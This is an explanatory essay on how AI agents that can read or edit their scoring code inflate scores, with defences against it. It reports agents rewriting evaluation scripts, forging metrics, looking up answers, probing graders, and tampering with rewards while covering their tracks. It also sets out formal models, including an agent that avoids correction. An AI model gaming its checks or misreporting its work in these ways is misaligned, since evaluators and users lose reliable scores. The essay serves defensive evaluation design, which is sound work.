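# Scoring Rules That AI Agents Can Read and Edit

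## Agents that can read and change the code that scores them

Developers of AI systems often use a program to score an AI's work. The program runs tests and computes a number, which determines what the AI learns from the attempt or which of several AIs people keep and use. When the AI works with files and a command line, the scoring program may well be stored with the work, where the AI can read it, edit it, or both. A high score may then reflect the AI's edits to the program, or what it learned by reading it, and be a poor measure of how well it did the job. Some people call this the problem of incentive transparency.

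In an invented example, a bank asks an AI agent to improve a classifier, a model that sorts loan applications into good and bad risks. An agent is an AI model, usually a language model, that repeatedly runs a command, looks at the result and chooses the next one. This agent works in a folder with two files. The script train_model.py trains the classifier, and evaluate.py tests it on a set of applications and prints the share it sorts correctly. The agent works on the training code for an hour and raises the classifier's accuracy to 0.81. Then it changes one line of evaluate.py, and the script prints 0.99. The classifier itself has not changed, so its true accuracy is still 0.81.

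Here evaluate.py is the scorer, the program that turns an agent's work into a score used to reward or select the agent. A scorer can also be another AI model or a written procedure. The intended goal is what the designer wants from the agent, in this case a classifier that does well on next year's applications. The score only approximates that goal, even when nobody changes the script. An agent has read access if it can see the scorer's code, tests or criteria. It has write access if it can change the scorer, its inputs or its reported result, whether in a file or while the program runs.

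In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) built three real versions of this folder, for credit risk, image and sentiment classification, and let agents based on two small open models propose edits to any file. The prompt asked for a better metric and did not mention tampering. In about half of the runs, the agents changed the evaluation script or otherwise altered how the metric came out. This is weak evidence about intent, because Atinafu and Cohen count any patch to the evaluation script as attempted tampering, and models with one to seven billion parameters may rewrite a file without much of a plan. It is better evidence that the reported metric can easily differ from the true one when agents can edit the script.

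This layout is not unusual. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) put the grading scripts next to the agent's work to match common practice. SWE-bench, a widely used test of coding agents, also keeps its test files in a workspace that the agent can read.

### Being trained on a reward and being selected by a score

A score can be used to train an agent or to select one. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task, the scorer returns a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the behavior in high-reward attempts more likely. In selection, somebody compares several agents, or several versions of one, and keeps the one with the best score without changing its parameters.

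If the bank uses the 0.99 as a reward, training makes the agent more likely to edit the evaluator again. The bank could instead use the score to choose between this agent and a rival that reached 0.84 without editing the script. Neither agent would learn anything, but the bank would buy the worse classifier. Most commercial models go through both training and selection. The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes how reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns of computation that led to reward. Developers then look at other evidence, such as test results from outside training, before deciding whether to release the model.

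Some agents cheat even in evaluations that don't reward them. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 rewrote scoring code in tests whose scores were never given to it as reward. METR's explanation is that o3 learned to cheat in training, where cheating earned reward, and that the tests resembled the training tasks closely enough for the behaviour to carry over. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* says that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Habits formed this way persist after the reward has gone, and the agent need not be thinking about reward when it acts on them.

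There is some evidence for this beyond METR's anecdotes. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open models, each made up of a model before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The models were tested in eight settings, from customer service to coding, where an unintended action would score well. In all four pairs, the trained model exploited the scorer more often, by a relative 32% to 170%. The average rise was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, which is roughly what one would expect if the behavior came from training tasks that included a lot of code. Thaman found a larger gap between two models that share a base. DeepSeek-V3 exploited the scorer in 0.6% of runs, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning directly from that base, did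 so in 13.9%.

Neither comparison isolates the reward as the cause. The two DeepSeek models differ in everything that happened after their initial training, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that the untrained models sometimes could not get far enough into a task to exploit anything. Both comparisons point in the same direction, though, so a scorer used only for selection still has to withstand agents that learned to exploit scorers in other training.

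### Four combinations of access

The agent could have read access, write access, both, or neither. The table lists what it could do in the bank's folder in each case.

| | Cannot change evaluate.py, its data or its output | Can change them |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot read evaluate.py | Submit many versions of the classifier and keep whichever scores best, so that it fits the test set by trial and error | Overwrite the script with one that prints 0.99, or put 0.99 into the results file, without knowing how the script worked |
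| Can read evaluate.py | Find out what the script checks, and what it fails to check, and build the classifier to pass | Find the line that computes accuracy and change only that, so that the rest of the script looks normal |

An agent can inflate its score even if it can't read or change the scorer. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that trained legitimate classifiers and then wrote a loop that sent different cut-off values to the grading service. Without ever opening the scorer, it made 128 calls and kept the values that gave the highest accuracy on the hidden test set. Each reply revealed a little about the hidden answers, and 128 replies were enough to inflate the result. The automatic judge marked the submission as valid.

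An agent that can read its scoring code can learn what the code checks without trial and error. Thaman gave DeepSeek-R1-Zero a five-step machine-learning task, and the model opened the script that would check its submission. The script checked that a report contained three performance figures and that a model file existed, but it never loaded the model. R1-Zero made up plausible figures, saved an empty model file and passed every automated check. Only a recomputation on hidden data revealed the deception. This case is close to write access, because the script relied on figures that the agent itself had written. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 3.7 to summarise a set of articles, one of which was missing. The model read the file reward.py, found that it checked only the format of the answers, and invented a summary of the missing article in the right format.

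Sometimes the agent can read both the scoring rule and the answers. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a set of machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, the agent gets an evaluator it cannot alter and a public test set that includes the correct labels. The instructions forbid using those labels except through the evaluator, but making the evaluator read-only does not enforce this restriction.

An agent with write access can raise its score without understanding the scoring rule. The simplest case is a model that grades itself. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small models on tasks where the grade a model gave its own answer became its reward. When one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, summarised news articles, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. The same model reached an accuracy of about 0.20 with outside grading,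 so the self-grading model was worse at the task as well as overrated.

In METR's transcripts, o3 both read and changed the running program that scored it. When asked for a fast piece of numerical code, it searched that program for the correct answer the scorer had already computed, returned that answer, and disabled the step that would have let the scorer time it properly. In another run, it redefined "equal" so that any comparison between its output and the right answer came out true. Both tricks worked without editing a scoring file on disk, because the submitted code ran inside the same program as the scorer. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026), a study of benchmarks for coding agents, also looks beyond the test files. An agent may also be able to reach the software that the tests call, the data they load and the results they write out, and the verdict depends on all of these.

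An agent that can read the scoring code can fit its work to the rule, and one that can edit the code can replace the rule. If the bank's agent only read evaluate.py and tuned the classifier to the test applications, a designer can still conclude from the 0.99 that the classifier sorts those applications correctly. That conclusion no longer follows if the agent rewrote the script, because the score then reflects the new script rather than the classifier.

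### How access relates to reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score without achieving the intended goal, and researchers studied it before agents had file systems. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term in its title as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of its examples, a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block over. Some writers use "reward hacking" only for exploits aimed at the measurement and "specification gaming" more broadly. The difference matters little when designing a scorer, so the two terms can be used interchangeably.

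Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal definition. Call a way of behaving a policy, written π, and call the score a proxy, because it stands in for the true reward that the designer cares about. Let J(π) be the average total reward that a policy collects. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

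In words, switching from π to π′ raises the score but makes the real outcome worse. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. If the robot gets one point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the proxy is crude but unhackable, since no choice of rooms scores higher while being worse for the owner. If it gets a point only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and has a true value of 1, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and has a true value of 2. The bank's score is also hackable, because an agent that reports 0.99 when its true figure is 0.81 outranks the rival that honestly reports 0.84.

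Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all policies, including randomised ones, a proxy and a true reward can be unhackable only when one of them ranks all policies equally. Practically every useful score is therefore hackable by their definition. A later definition, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), counts an agent as hacking only if maximising the proxy leaves the true reward below that of an ordinary base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic task. By that test, an agent that reached 0.81 and then faked 0.99 would not be hacking if the bank's own engineer would have stopped at 0.78. That seems a reasonable way to measure harm to the outcome, but it is little help to someone who has to choose between agents and needs the reported score to be correct.

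Both definitions concern which policies exist. They leave open whether an agent will find the bad one, and this is where access comes in.

In the best-known historical case of reward hacking, the agent had no access to the code that scored it. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% more than human players. According to OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), the platform that ran the game showed agents only the pixels on a screen and accepted only keyboard and mouse commands, so the agent could not read or edit the game's code. METR points out that it also had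 no general knowledge of boats or races from which to work out what its designers wanted. An agent can therefore hack a reward without access to the scorer or any grasp of the intended goal. By contrast, when METR asked o3 whether one of its cheating plans matched the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten.

Access to the scoring code mostly makes hacking easier. Agents of the CoastRunners generation started from random actions and, by OpenAI's description, needed tens of millions of trials to learn what raised their score. A language model with read access can open the scoring script in a single command. Cheating may then take less effort than doing the task. In one of Thaman's tasks, an agent had to extract certain records from a large log, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. o3 listed the directory, noticed a file of precomputed answers that belonged to the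 grader, and copied them in two steps. The answers were correct, so checking only the result would not have revealed the shortcut.

Thaman argues that exploits appear when they are simpler than honest work, and tested this by making the honest work harder while leaving the available exploits unchanged. The typical honest solution grew from 12 steps to 23, and the exploit rate rose in all 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had not exploited anything on the standard tasks, and their rates rose to 1.8% and 1.2%, increases too small to mean much individually. Read access has a similar effect because it makes exploits easier. This fits METR's finding that o3 cheated far more on tasks where it could see the whole scoring function, although those tasks also differed in other ways.

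Write access also makes reward tampering possible, which the boat could not do. Reward tampering is reward hacking in which the agent changes the scoring process itself. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) formally analyses when an agent has an incentive to tamper, and separates tampering with the reward function from tampering with the information that goes into it. In the bank's folder, an agent could do the first by editing evaluate.py and the second by swapping the file of test applications for an easier one. The paper also distinguishes tampering from "gaming" a reward function that stays intact, whereas Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and consider the boundary somewhat imprecise. The distinction is still useful in practice because, as Africa and Ting observe, a badly specified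 reward calls for a better specification, while tampering calls for an arrangement in which the agent cannot control its reward signal. Improving the accuracy formula in evaluate.py would not have protected the bank from an agent that could delete the formula.

Designers still give agents access to the scoring code because an agent has to know its task, and the code is often the most exact written description of it. People also want to inspect the rules that determine AI systems' rewards, and an agent can generally read any rule that the public can read.

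## List what the agent can reach and test the list

To decide whether to trust a score, a designer can begin by listing every way the agent could learn about the score or affect it. Each entry needs a defense beside it. The designer then has to test the list by searching for missing entries, because even careful people leave some out.

Most of the measures in the table below come from three sources. In *sudo L7*, Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 60 software-engineering tasks and graded each attempt in the container, or isolated environment, where the agent had just worked. Grading there is risky, so they needed many safeguards. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reran two public coding benchmarks for the software company Cursor after closing the main routes to their answers. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards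 agency NIST, searched the logs of its agent evaluations for cheating.

| Route | What could happen in the bank's folder | Defensive measure |
|---|---|---|
| Files in the workspace | The agent reads the test labels or edits evaluate.py | Remove answers and stray notes; restore the tests from a clean copy before grading |
| The process in which the agent's code runs | The classifier's code alters the scorer while both are running | Run them separately; treat test output as evidence, not as the verdict |
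| Repository history | A later version of the project contains the finished classifier | Replace the history with a single starting version |
| The network | The agent finds the test set or a published solution online | Block access by default and permit only what the task needs |
| Leftover processes | A program that the agent started changes files during grading | Stop the agent's processes and grade in a fresh environment |
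| The file that holds the grade | The agent writes 0.99 there in advance | Take the grade from the scorer's own output; flag any results file that existed before grading |
| Feedback on earlier submissions | Each reported accuracy reveals a little about the hidden labels | Limit the number of submissions and the detail of each reply |

### Where routes are easy to miss

Files other than tests can also give away answers. CAISI discovered that agents had found the solution to a hacking puzzle in a task configuration file, where someone had left it by accident. Searching for such files one at a time is unreliable. In the hardened version of the Reward Hacking Benchmark, Thaman instead chose what the agent would see: a read-only folder with the inputs for the current step, a folder for finished work, and a scratch folder that the grader ignores. The agent's environment contains nothing else from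 the task.

What the agent can reach also depends on timing. Heiner and colleagues copy the grading criteria into the container only after the agent's turn ends. A program that the agent left running could still read them, so they stop leftover processes before grading. They do this again after the tests, which may run the agent's code and start new processes. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) has agents repair broken online services. It stops the agent and then measures the service for three minutes under fresh traffic, so the repair has to hold without the agent's help. One test can also interfere with the next. *Who Grades the Agent?* describes a task whose tests ran two halves of a submission in the same environment, so the first half could overwrite the second. Using a fresh environment for each test prevents this.

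Graders usually have to run the agent's code, which can interfere with the tests as it runs. According to *Who Grades the Agent?*, a SWE-bench submission can include a configuration file that makes the test software report a pass even when tests fail. Heiner and colleagues therefore never use test output as the score. They give it to a grading model together with a record of the agent's changes, so that edits to the tests are visible. Their software makes this record without relying on the project's version-control settings, which the agent could have altered to hide an edit.

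When the scorer is a model, the agent can also try to influence its score by writing text addressed to the grader. Heiner and colleagues' grader ignores instruction files in the workspace, and they mark the agent's output with tags so that the grader can't mistake it for part of the grading prompt. The content of a submission can disrupt ordinary grading programs too. *Who Grades the Agent?* reports this flaw in one of its own graders, which used a number from the submission to decide how much memory to reserve. A huge number could have exhausted the machine's memory.

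It is hard to block an agent's network access without spoiling the task, because agents often need to install software. Jain blocked all traffic except to approved package registries, the servers that distribute software libraries. That may still let an agent download the answer. CAISI saw o3 install the latest version of a library whose bug it was supposed to fix, and then read the fix in the installed code. CAISI says in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that it is moving its coding evaluations fully offline, but that its cybersecurity evaluations will still allow package installation and access to some approved sites.

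Agents can also misuse a service they are allowed to reach. *Who Grades the Agent?* describes how agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations used the shared credentials of a package server to pass notes between runs. A list of permitted addresses would not have prevented this, so the designer should also list what the agent may do at each address.

The agent that made 128 calls to a grading service learned from feedback of a single number per call. More detailed feedback reveals more. In the coding tasks of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, the agent has three attempts and sees the expected output of every test after each one, so it can copy those outputs into its code.

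Software can do part of this work. *BenchShield* (2026) presents a tool that works out the routes from a benchmark's files and configuration, then checks whether a run used one.

### How often models use such routes

The Reward Hacking Benchmark measures how often agents take shortcuts when an honest solution exists. Its four families of tasks involve processing data, searching logs, speeding up code and rebuilding a dataset from fragments. Thaman tested 13 models without network access, giving each one ten instances per family and 35 chains of up to seven linked tasks. The prompt didn't mention grading or monitoring. Software logged every command and file access, and fixed rules sorted suspicious behaviour into six categories. Thaman then checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand. The rules had correctly flagged 47 of the first 50, and none of the unflagged runs contained an exploit.

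DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest exploit rate of the 13 models, at 13.9% (95% interval 10.0% to 18.5%). The interval for DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on imitating examples, was 0.1% to 2.6%, so the gap between the two is too large to be chance. The gap appears in all four families. OpenAI's models show a similar pattern, with 0.9% for GPT-4o and between 6.8% and 11.8% for four reasoning models in which reinforcement learning played a larger part. The OpenAI models also differ in ability, so their results are weaker evidence than the DeepSeek comparison.

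The most common exploits were forging the output of a skipped step (31%) and using leaked information (24%). A designer who protected only the scoring code would have missed more than half of the exploits. Thaman also tested four defences: restricted file access, randomised intermediate outputs, checks on each step, and a protected grader outside the agent's environment. Each defence alone cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to between 3.8% and 5.2%. All four together cut it to 0.8%, and the agents solved about as many tasks as before. This is good evidence for covering the whole list before perfecting any one item, at least against the exploits these models found.

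Some routes don't involve files. Five of the eight settings that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built are not coding tasks. In one, a customer-service agent is supposed to end each conversation by sharing a rating link, and the exploit is to withhold it from angry customers more often than from friendly ones. In another, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. Of the three coding settings, one has a missing task description, and the other two are sets of programming problems with one incorrect test each, so an agent that passes every test in those two must have fitted its code to the incorrect test.

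Every frontier model in the study exploited the scorer at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and the two Claude models, Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, did so least. All six models tested at both low and high reasoning effort exploited it more at high effort, although the error bars overlapped for three of them. Instructions helped more in some settings than in others. When the prompt told agents to skip any task they couldn't solve, the rate of invented answers to the missing task fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, whose rate was 7%. Forbidding the specific exploit brought rates close to zero in the sales setting but made only a small difference on the programming problems. A designer could not forbid every exploit by name, because nobody knows them all in advance.

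These settings make an opportunity easy to see, so the rates are better evidence of what models will do when they notice a way to raise their score than of how often they find one in ordinary work. The settings still add an item to the list that a search of the folder would miss. An agent that chooses which customers or cases reach the scorer can raise its score without touching a file. The company in the customer-service example could prevent this by sending the link to every customer itself.

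CAISI's figures come from evaluations that weren't designed to tempt agents to cheat. Hamin and Edelman report successful cheating in 0.1% to 4.8% of logs, depending on the benchmark and the kind of cheating, and call these figures lower bounds. The 4.8% figure comes from a hacking benchmark where agents had to exploit a particular vulnerability in a server. Some agents instead flooded the server until it crashed, and the scorer counted this as success.

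### Attempts that could have changed the score

Failed attempts were much more common than successful ones in CAISI's logs. All 14 models tried to guess the answer to at least one hacking puzzle, and none guessed right. A few edited the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but the scorer restores those tests before grading, so the edits had no effect.

In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small coding agent, ran it on SWE-bench Verified and had three language models judge the suspicious runs. For each kind of exploit, the judges recorded whether it was present and whether it was effective, meaning that it could plausibly have changed the reward. Weakening a test counts as effective if the scorer leaves that test in place, but as present and ineffective if the scorer will overwrite it. An exploit is also present but ineffective if the agent obtains the hidden tests and doesn't use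 them.

By this rubric, the agent attempted an exploit in about 2% to 3% of runs at each stage of training. Kim and colleagues report that no attempt was effective, but their appendix describes a run that they call a confirmed effective case, so the true count may not be zero. Someone testing a list of routes should look first at effective attempts, because each one reveals a gap. A comparison between models should count all attempts, since an agent that tries blocked routes will probably use any open one it finds.

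Even an effective exploit may change the total score less than one would expect. Jain used a model to audit 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest reasoning setting, on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from bugs that developers had already fixed in public. The agent found the fix online in 57% of the runs and in the repository's history in 9%. It had looked up 63% of its successful solutions. When Jain closed both routes, the agent's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The solutions it looked up had contributed about 55 points, but the score fell by only 14, so the agent could apparently have fixed roughly three-quarters of those bugs by itself. Some of the 14 points may reflect the loss of legitimate help from the internet. To measure how much a route distorts a score, the designer has to run the evaluation with the route open and with it closed.

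### Testing the finished list

Atinafu and Cohen tested their folders with scripted attacks, an agent that changed nothing, and ordinary agents. Anyone with a list of routes can run the same tests.

Scripted attacks show the worst case. The designer writes at least one attack for each route and checks that the defence stops it. One successful attack proves there is a gap. Repeating a failed script adds little because it will usually fail in the same way, so the designer should try different attacks instead. The attacker should be able to read the grading code, since a published benchmark's code may already be in a model's training data.

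Scripts only cover routes that somebody has thought of. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes BenchJack, an auditing agent that inspects a benchmark and builds a working exploit meant to score as high as possible without solving any of the tasks. *Who Grades the Agent?* reports that BenchJack reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks and that, after a round of repairs, it still found working exploits in two of them. Testers can add every attack such an agent finds to the scripts and rerun it whenever the scorer changes.

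An agent that does nothing should fail the task and set off no alarms. Fu and colleagues require that, on each of their tasks, a do-nothing run fails and a known good solution passes. The good solution also helps test the alarms, because an idle agent never does the ordinary things that look suspicious. Kim and colleagues' first-stage rules flagged 21.3% of runs, more than eight times as many as the judges confirmed. Many of the false alarms came from normal debugging, such as reading old versions of the code to find when a bug appeared.

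Ordinary agents, given the prompt and tools they will have in real use, show typical behaviour, but somebody then has to read what they did. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a system in which several models each read the full record of a run, a rubric and the intended solution, then rate their confidence that the agent cheated. CAISI averages the ratings, and people check the successful cases. It found it useful to start with overzealous reviewers and reduce the false alarms later. Among models that reveal their reasoning, Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of exploits, so a reviewer who read only the reasoning would have missed the other 28%.

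Reviewers do not need to decide whether the agent knew it was breaking a rule. CAISI's *Background* argues that only the evaluator's intent matters for the validity of a measurement. A bank that buys the wrong classifier has the same problem whether or not the agent meant to mislead it.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose that an ordinary agent exploits the scorer in a share p of runs and that the runs are independent. The chance of seeing n clean runs in a row is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

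p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

With no exploit in 120 runs, the upper bound on the exploit rate is about 2.5%. (A two-sided interval, which Atinafu and Cohen use for their 120 scripted attacks per condition, gives about 3%.) This does not rule out the lower rates that researchers have measured. DeepSeek-V3, for example, exploited Thaman's code-optimisation tasks in 0.7% of runs. An agent with that rate would have a 43% chance of producing no exploits in 120 runs. Ruling out a rate of 0.7% takes about 430 runs without an exploit, or about 680 runs if one of them contains an exploit. Thaman paid between $5 and $50 per run for frontier models, so 430 runs would cost roughly $2,000 to $22,000.

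The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch every exploit. If they caught only 72%, the upper bound on the true exploit rate after 120 runs with no detected exploits would be 3.4%.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption. In CAISI's hacking benchmark, several models exploited the same few tasks, which suggests that some tasks have a gap and others don't. Suppose 120 runs consist of 40 attempts at each of three tasks. If each task either always or never yields an exploit, those runs amount to three observations, and the bound for a new task is 63%. If all the runs are independent, the bound is 2.5%. The correct bound will usually lie between the two, and closer to 2.5% if the designer spreads the runs over many tasks. Heiner and colleagues face the same problem with their pass rates. For a model that makes three attempts at each of 60 tasks and passes half of them, they give a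 margin of 7.3 points if attempts at the same task are independent and 12.7 if they always have the same result.

### Why a stronger model needs new runs

Such a bound applies only to one model with one prompt on one set of tasks. A stronger model may notice routes that the earlier one overlooked. Jain describes an agent that couldn't reproduce a bug because its environment contained a version of the program that already had the fix. The agent inferred that somebody had solved the problem and went looking for the answer. Nobody would have listed the program's version as a route to the score, and a weaker agent might not have drawn that inference.

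Jain's comparison of models shows how misleading the earlier runs can be. Closing off the network and the repository history lowered Claude Opus 4.6's scores on SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual by less than one point each. A designer who had tested only that model could reasonably have left both routes open. For Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting, the same change lowered the scores by 14.1 and 9.1 points, respectively. OpenAI's models did not show the same increase, and the size of the drop also depended on the prompt. Newer models don't always exploit more. In Thaman's benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an exploit rate of 3.9%, and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of zero. But a designer can't tell from clean runs with the old model whether the next one will exploit more.

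AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that more capable models could also put more effort into concealing what they do. The old reviewing methods may then miss exploits that they would once have caught. The scripted attacks remain useful, because a defence that stops a particular attack should stop it whichever model tries it. But the search for new attacks and the runs with ordinary agents have to start again with each new model.

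## Keep the scoring code out of the agent's write access

Write access to the scorer is usually the first thing to remove, since the bank's agent can improve a classifier without changing the script that grades it. Removing it also makes sense in theory, because changing the scorer is often the best plan available to an agent that maximises its reward.

Africa and Ting prove this for an extreme case. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that tampering always earns 1 and is possible at every step, and that honest work earns at most r per step, where r is less than 1. Let γ be the agent's discount factor, a number below 1 by which it multiplies a reward for each step of delay. An agent that always tampers collects 1 + γ + γ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ). An agent that works honestly for one step and then does whatever pays best collects at most r + γ/(1 − γ). Tampering straight away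 is therefore better by at least

1/(1 − γ) − [r + γ/(1 − γ)] = 1 − r.

This is positive for every γ, however patient the agent is. If the bank's agent can honestly earn at most 0.81 per step, it gains at least 0.19 by tampering. Real attempts can fail or get caught, and a language model may not be maximising reward at all, so the proof can't be used to predict how often agents will tamper. It does show that the incentive exists even when the score is well designed.

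### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues study the incentive more generally by making the reward function part of the world that the agent can change. In an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, the world is in some state S at each time step, the agent's action influences the next state, and a fixed function assigns a reward to each state. In their version, the function has settings, written Θ, that can change as well. The agent receives R(S; Θ) with whatever settings are in force at the time, while the designer cares about the reward under the settings they intended. At time 1, an agent that maximises future reward tries to make this sum as large as possible:

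R(S₂; Θ₂) + R(S₃; Θ₃) + R(S₄; Θ₄) + …

The agent can raise the sum by bringing about better states, as the designer hopes, or by changing the settings. Both count equally.

In their running example, an agent moves around a small grid and pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds and no rocks. At each step the agent receives

Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area),

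where each setting is either +1 or −1. The grid has a tile for each setting, and the agent reverses the sign by standing on it. The settings start out wrong, so that rocks earn reward and diamonds don't. If the agent walks over the user's tile, the user corrects them to +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks.

A standard agent makes both settings +1 and collects everything. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, it receives 2 per step, but the user values this outcome at 1 − 1 = 0. An agent that let the user correct the settings and then delivered only the diamond would receive 1 per step, and the user would also value the result at 1.

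### Judging the future by the present reward function

Everitt and colleagues' best-known remedy is current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function. They trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite themselves. The agent still predicts the states that each plan would lead to, but it scores all of them with the reward function it has now:

R(S₂; Θ₁) + R(S₃; Θ₁) + R(S₄; Θ₁) + …

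Only the subscripts of Θ have changed. The settings Θ₁ are already in place when the agent chooses its action, so it can't influence them, and changing the later settings adds nothing to this sum. An agent of this kind in the bank's folder would predict the score that today's evaluate.py would give the classifier after each plan. If the plan is to edit evaluate.py, that score is still 0.81.

If somebody changes the reward function later, the agent will start pursuing something else. An agent that takes this into account when it plans has a reason to keep its present function. In the grid, it doesn't use the tiles to inflate its reward, but it avoids the user, who wants to correct it, and goes on collecting rocks. An agent designed to plan on the false assumption that its present function will last forever has no reason to avoid the user, so it gets corrected and collects diamonds.

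Everitt and colleagues don't choose between these two designs, because the better one depends on whether accidental changes to the reward function are a bigger worry than errors the user will need to correct. Scorers for AI agents often contain errors, so an agent that accepts corrections seems the better choice. Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that treat the reward function as something to learn.

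| Design | Behaviour in the grid | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise whatever reward arrives | Makes both settings +1 and collects everything | None, but it may tamper |
| Use the present function and plan for later changes to it | Avoids the user and the tiles; collects rocks | The function has no direct effect on the world, gives no information about how the world will change, and scores only states of the world |
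| Use the present function and ignore later changes | Accepts the correction, leaves the tiles alone and collects diamonds | The function has no direct effect on the world and scores only states of the world |
| Learn the intended function from what the user says or does | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds | Similar conditions for the user's data, and a correct model of how the data reflect the user's wishes |
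| Predict which function the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a harmless fixed policy | Collects diamonds | The same conditions as for planning with later changes, and an agent that can learn how the user makes updates |

These assumptions can fail. For example, an agent might change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate with them. The function would then affect the world directly, because other people or agents respond to it. A reward function that outsiders can read may well violate the assumption that it has no such direct effect.

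Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, tested current-RF optimization in a similar grid. The reward function started out correct, the rocks outnumbered the diamonds, and the agent could push a word that determined which of the two earned reward. A standard agent soon learned to push the word and collect rocks. The current-RF agent didn't tamper. It did much better at collecting diamonds but received less reward, so comparing the agents by reward alone would have favored the one that tampered.

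The experiment was easier than most real cases. The current-RF agent learned one estimate of future rocks and another of future diamonds, and maximised whichever the present function rewarded. This works if the designer knows every goal the function might specify. More generally, the agent has to predict the results of its plans and use the present function to score them. It therefore needs some kind of read access to the scorer, but not write access.

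Developers usually train language models with algorithms that reinforce whatever earned reward, without any explicit planning of this kind. Everitt and colleagues expected such algorithms to be harder to convert into current-RF optimizers. They also doubted that isolating the reward function would work forever, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. That is a good reason to continue research on incentives. But somebody who runs a coding agent today can't easily do this conversion, so moving the scorer out of the agent's reach is more practical.

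### Deceiving a reward function that stays intact

An agent can also falsify the reward function's input without changing the function. In another version of the grid, the agent and the reward function receive the same view of four nearby squares. By visiting a special tile, the agent can add a fake diamond to the view, which Everitt and colleagues compare to taping a picture to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by covering all four squares with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area. Current-RF optimization doesn't prevent this, because the current function also gives the faked view a high score.

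Using the same camera for navigation and scoring discourages this kind of tampering a little, because an agent that covers the camera can no longer see where it is going. The bank's agent would not lose anything it needs by replacing the test applications with easier ones, since it doesn't use them to train the classifier.

One remedy that Everitt and colleagues discuss is a reward function that takes the agent's whole history of actions and observations into account. If some fixed way of behaving reliably completes the task, such a function can reward the agent only while it behaves that way. They concede that this is of little practical use, because anyone who could write the function could program the behaviour directly.

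The other remedy is to reward the agent according to what it believes about the world, since an agent that taped up a fake diamond can still know where the real ones are. This works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly, the agent's observations sometimes reveal real progress, and the agent has no reason to alter the part of itself that forms the beliefs. Reading a language model's beliefs accurately enough to base a reward on them would be hard. Keeping a separate copy of the test applications is much easier for the bank, and protecting the scoring script would help little if the test data were left unprotected.

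### What language models do with write access

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes an early experiment on tampering by language models. Carson Denison and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, from echoing a user's political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. They then gave the model access to a file that appeared to compute its reward, a setting it had never been trained in. It changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials and covered its tracks in seven of those. A model trained only to be helpful made no attempts in 100,000 trials.

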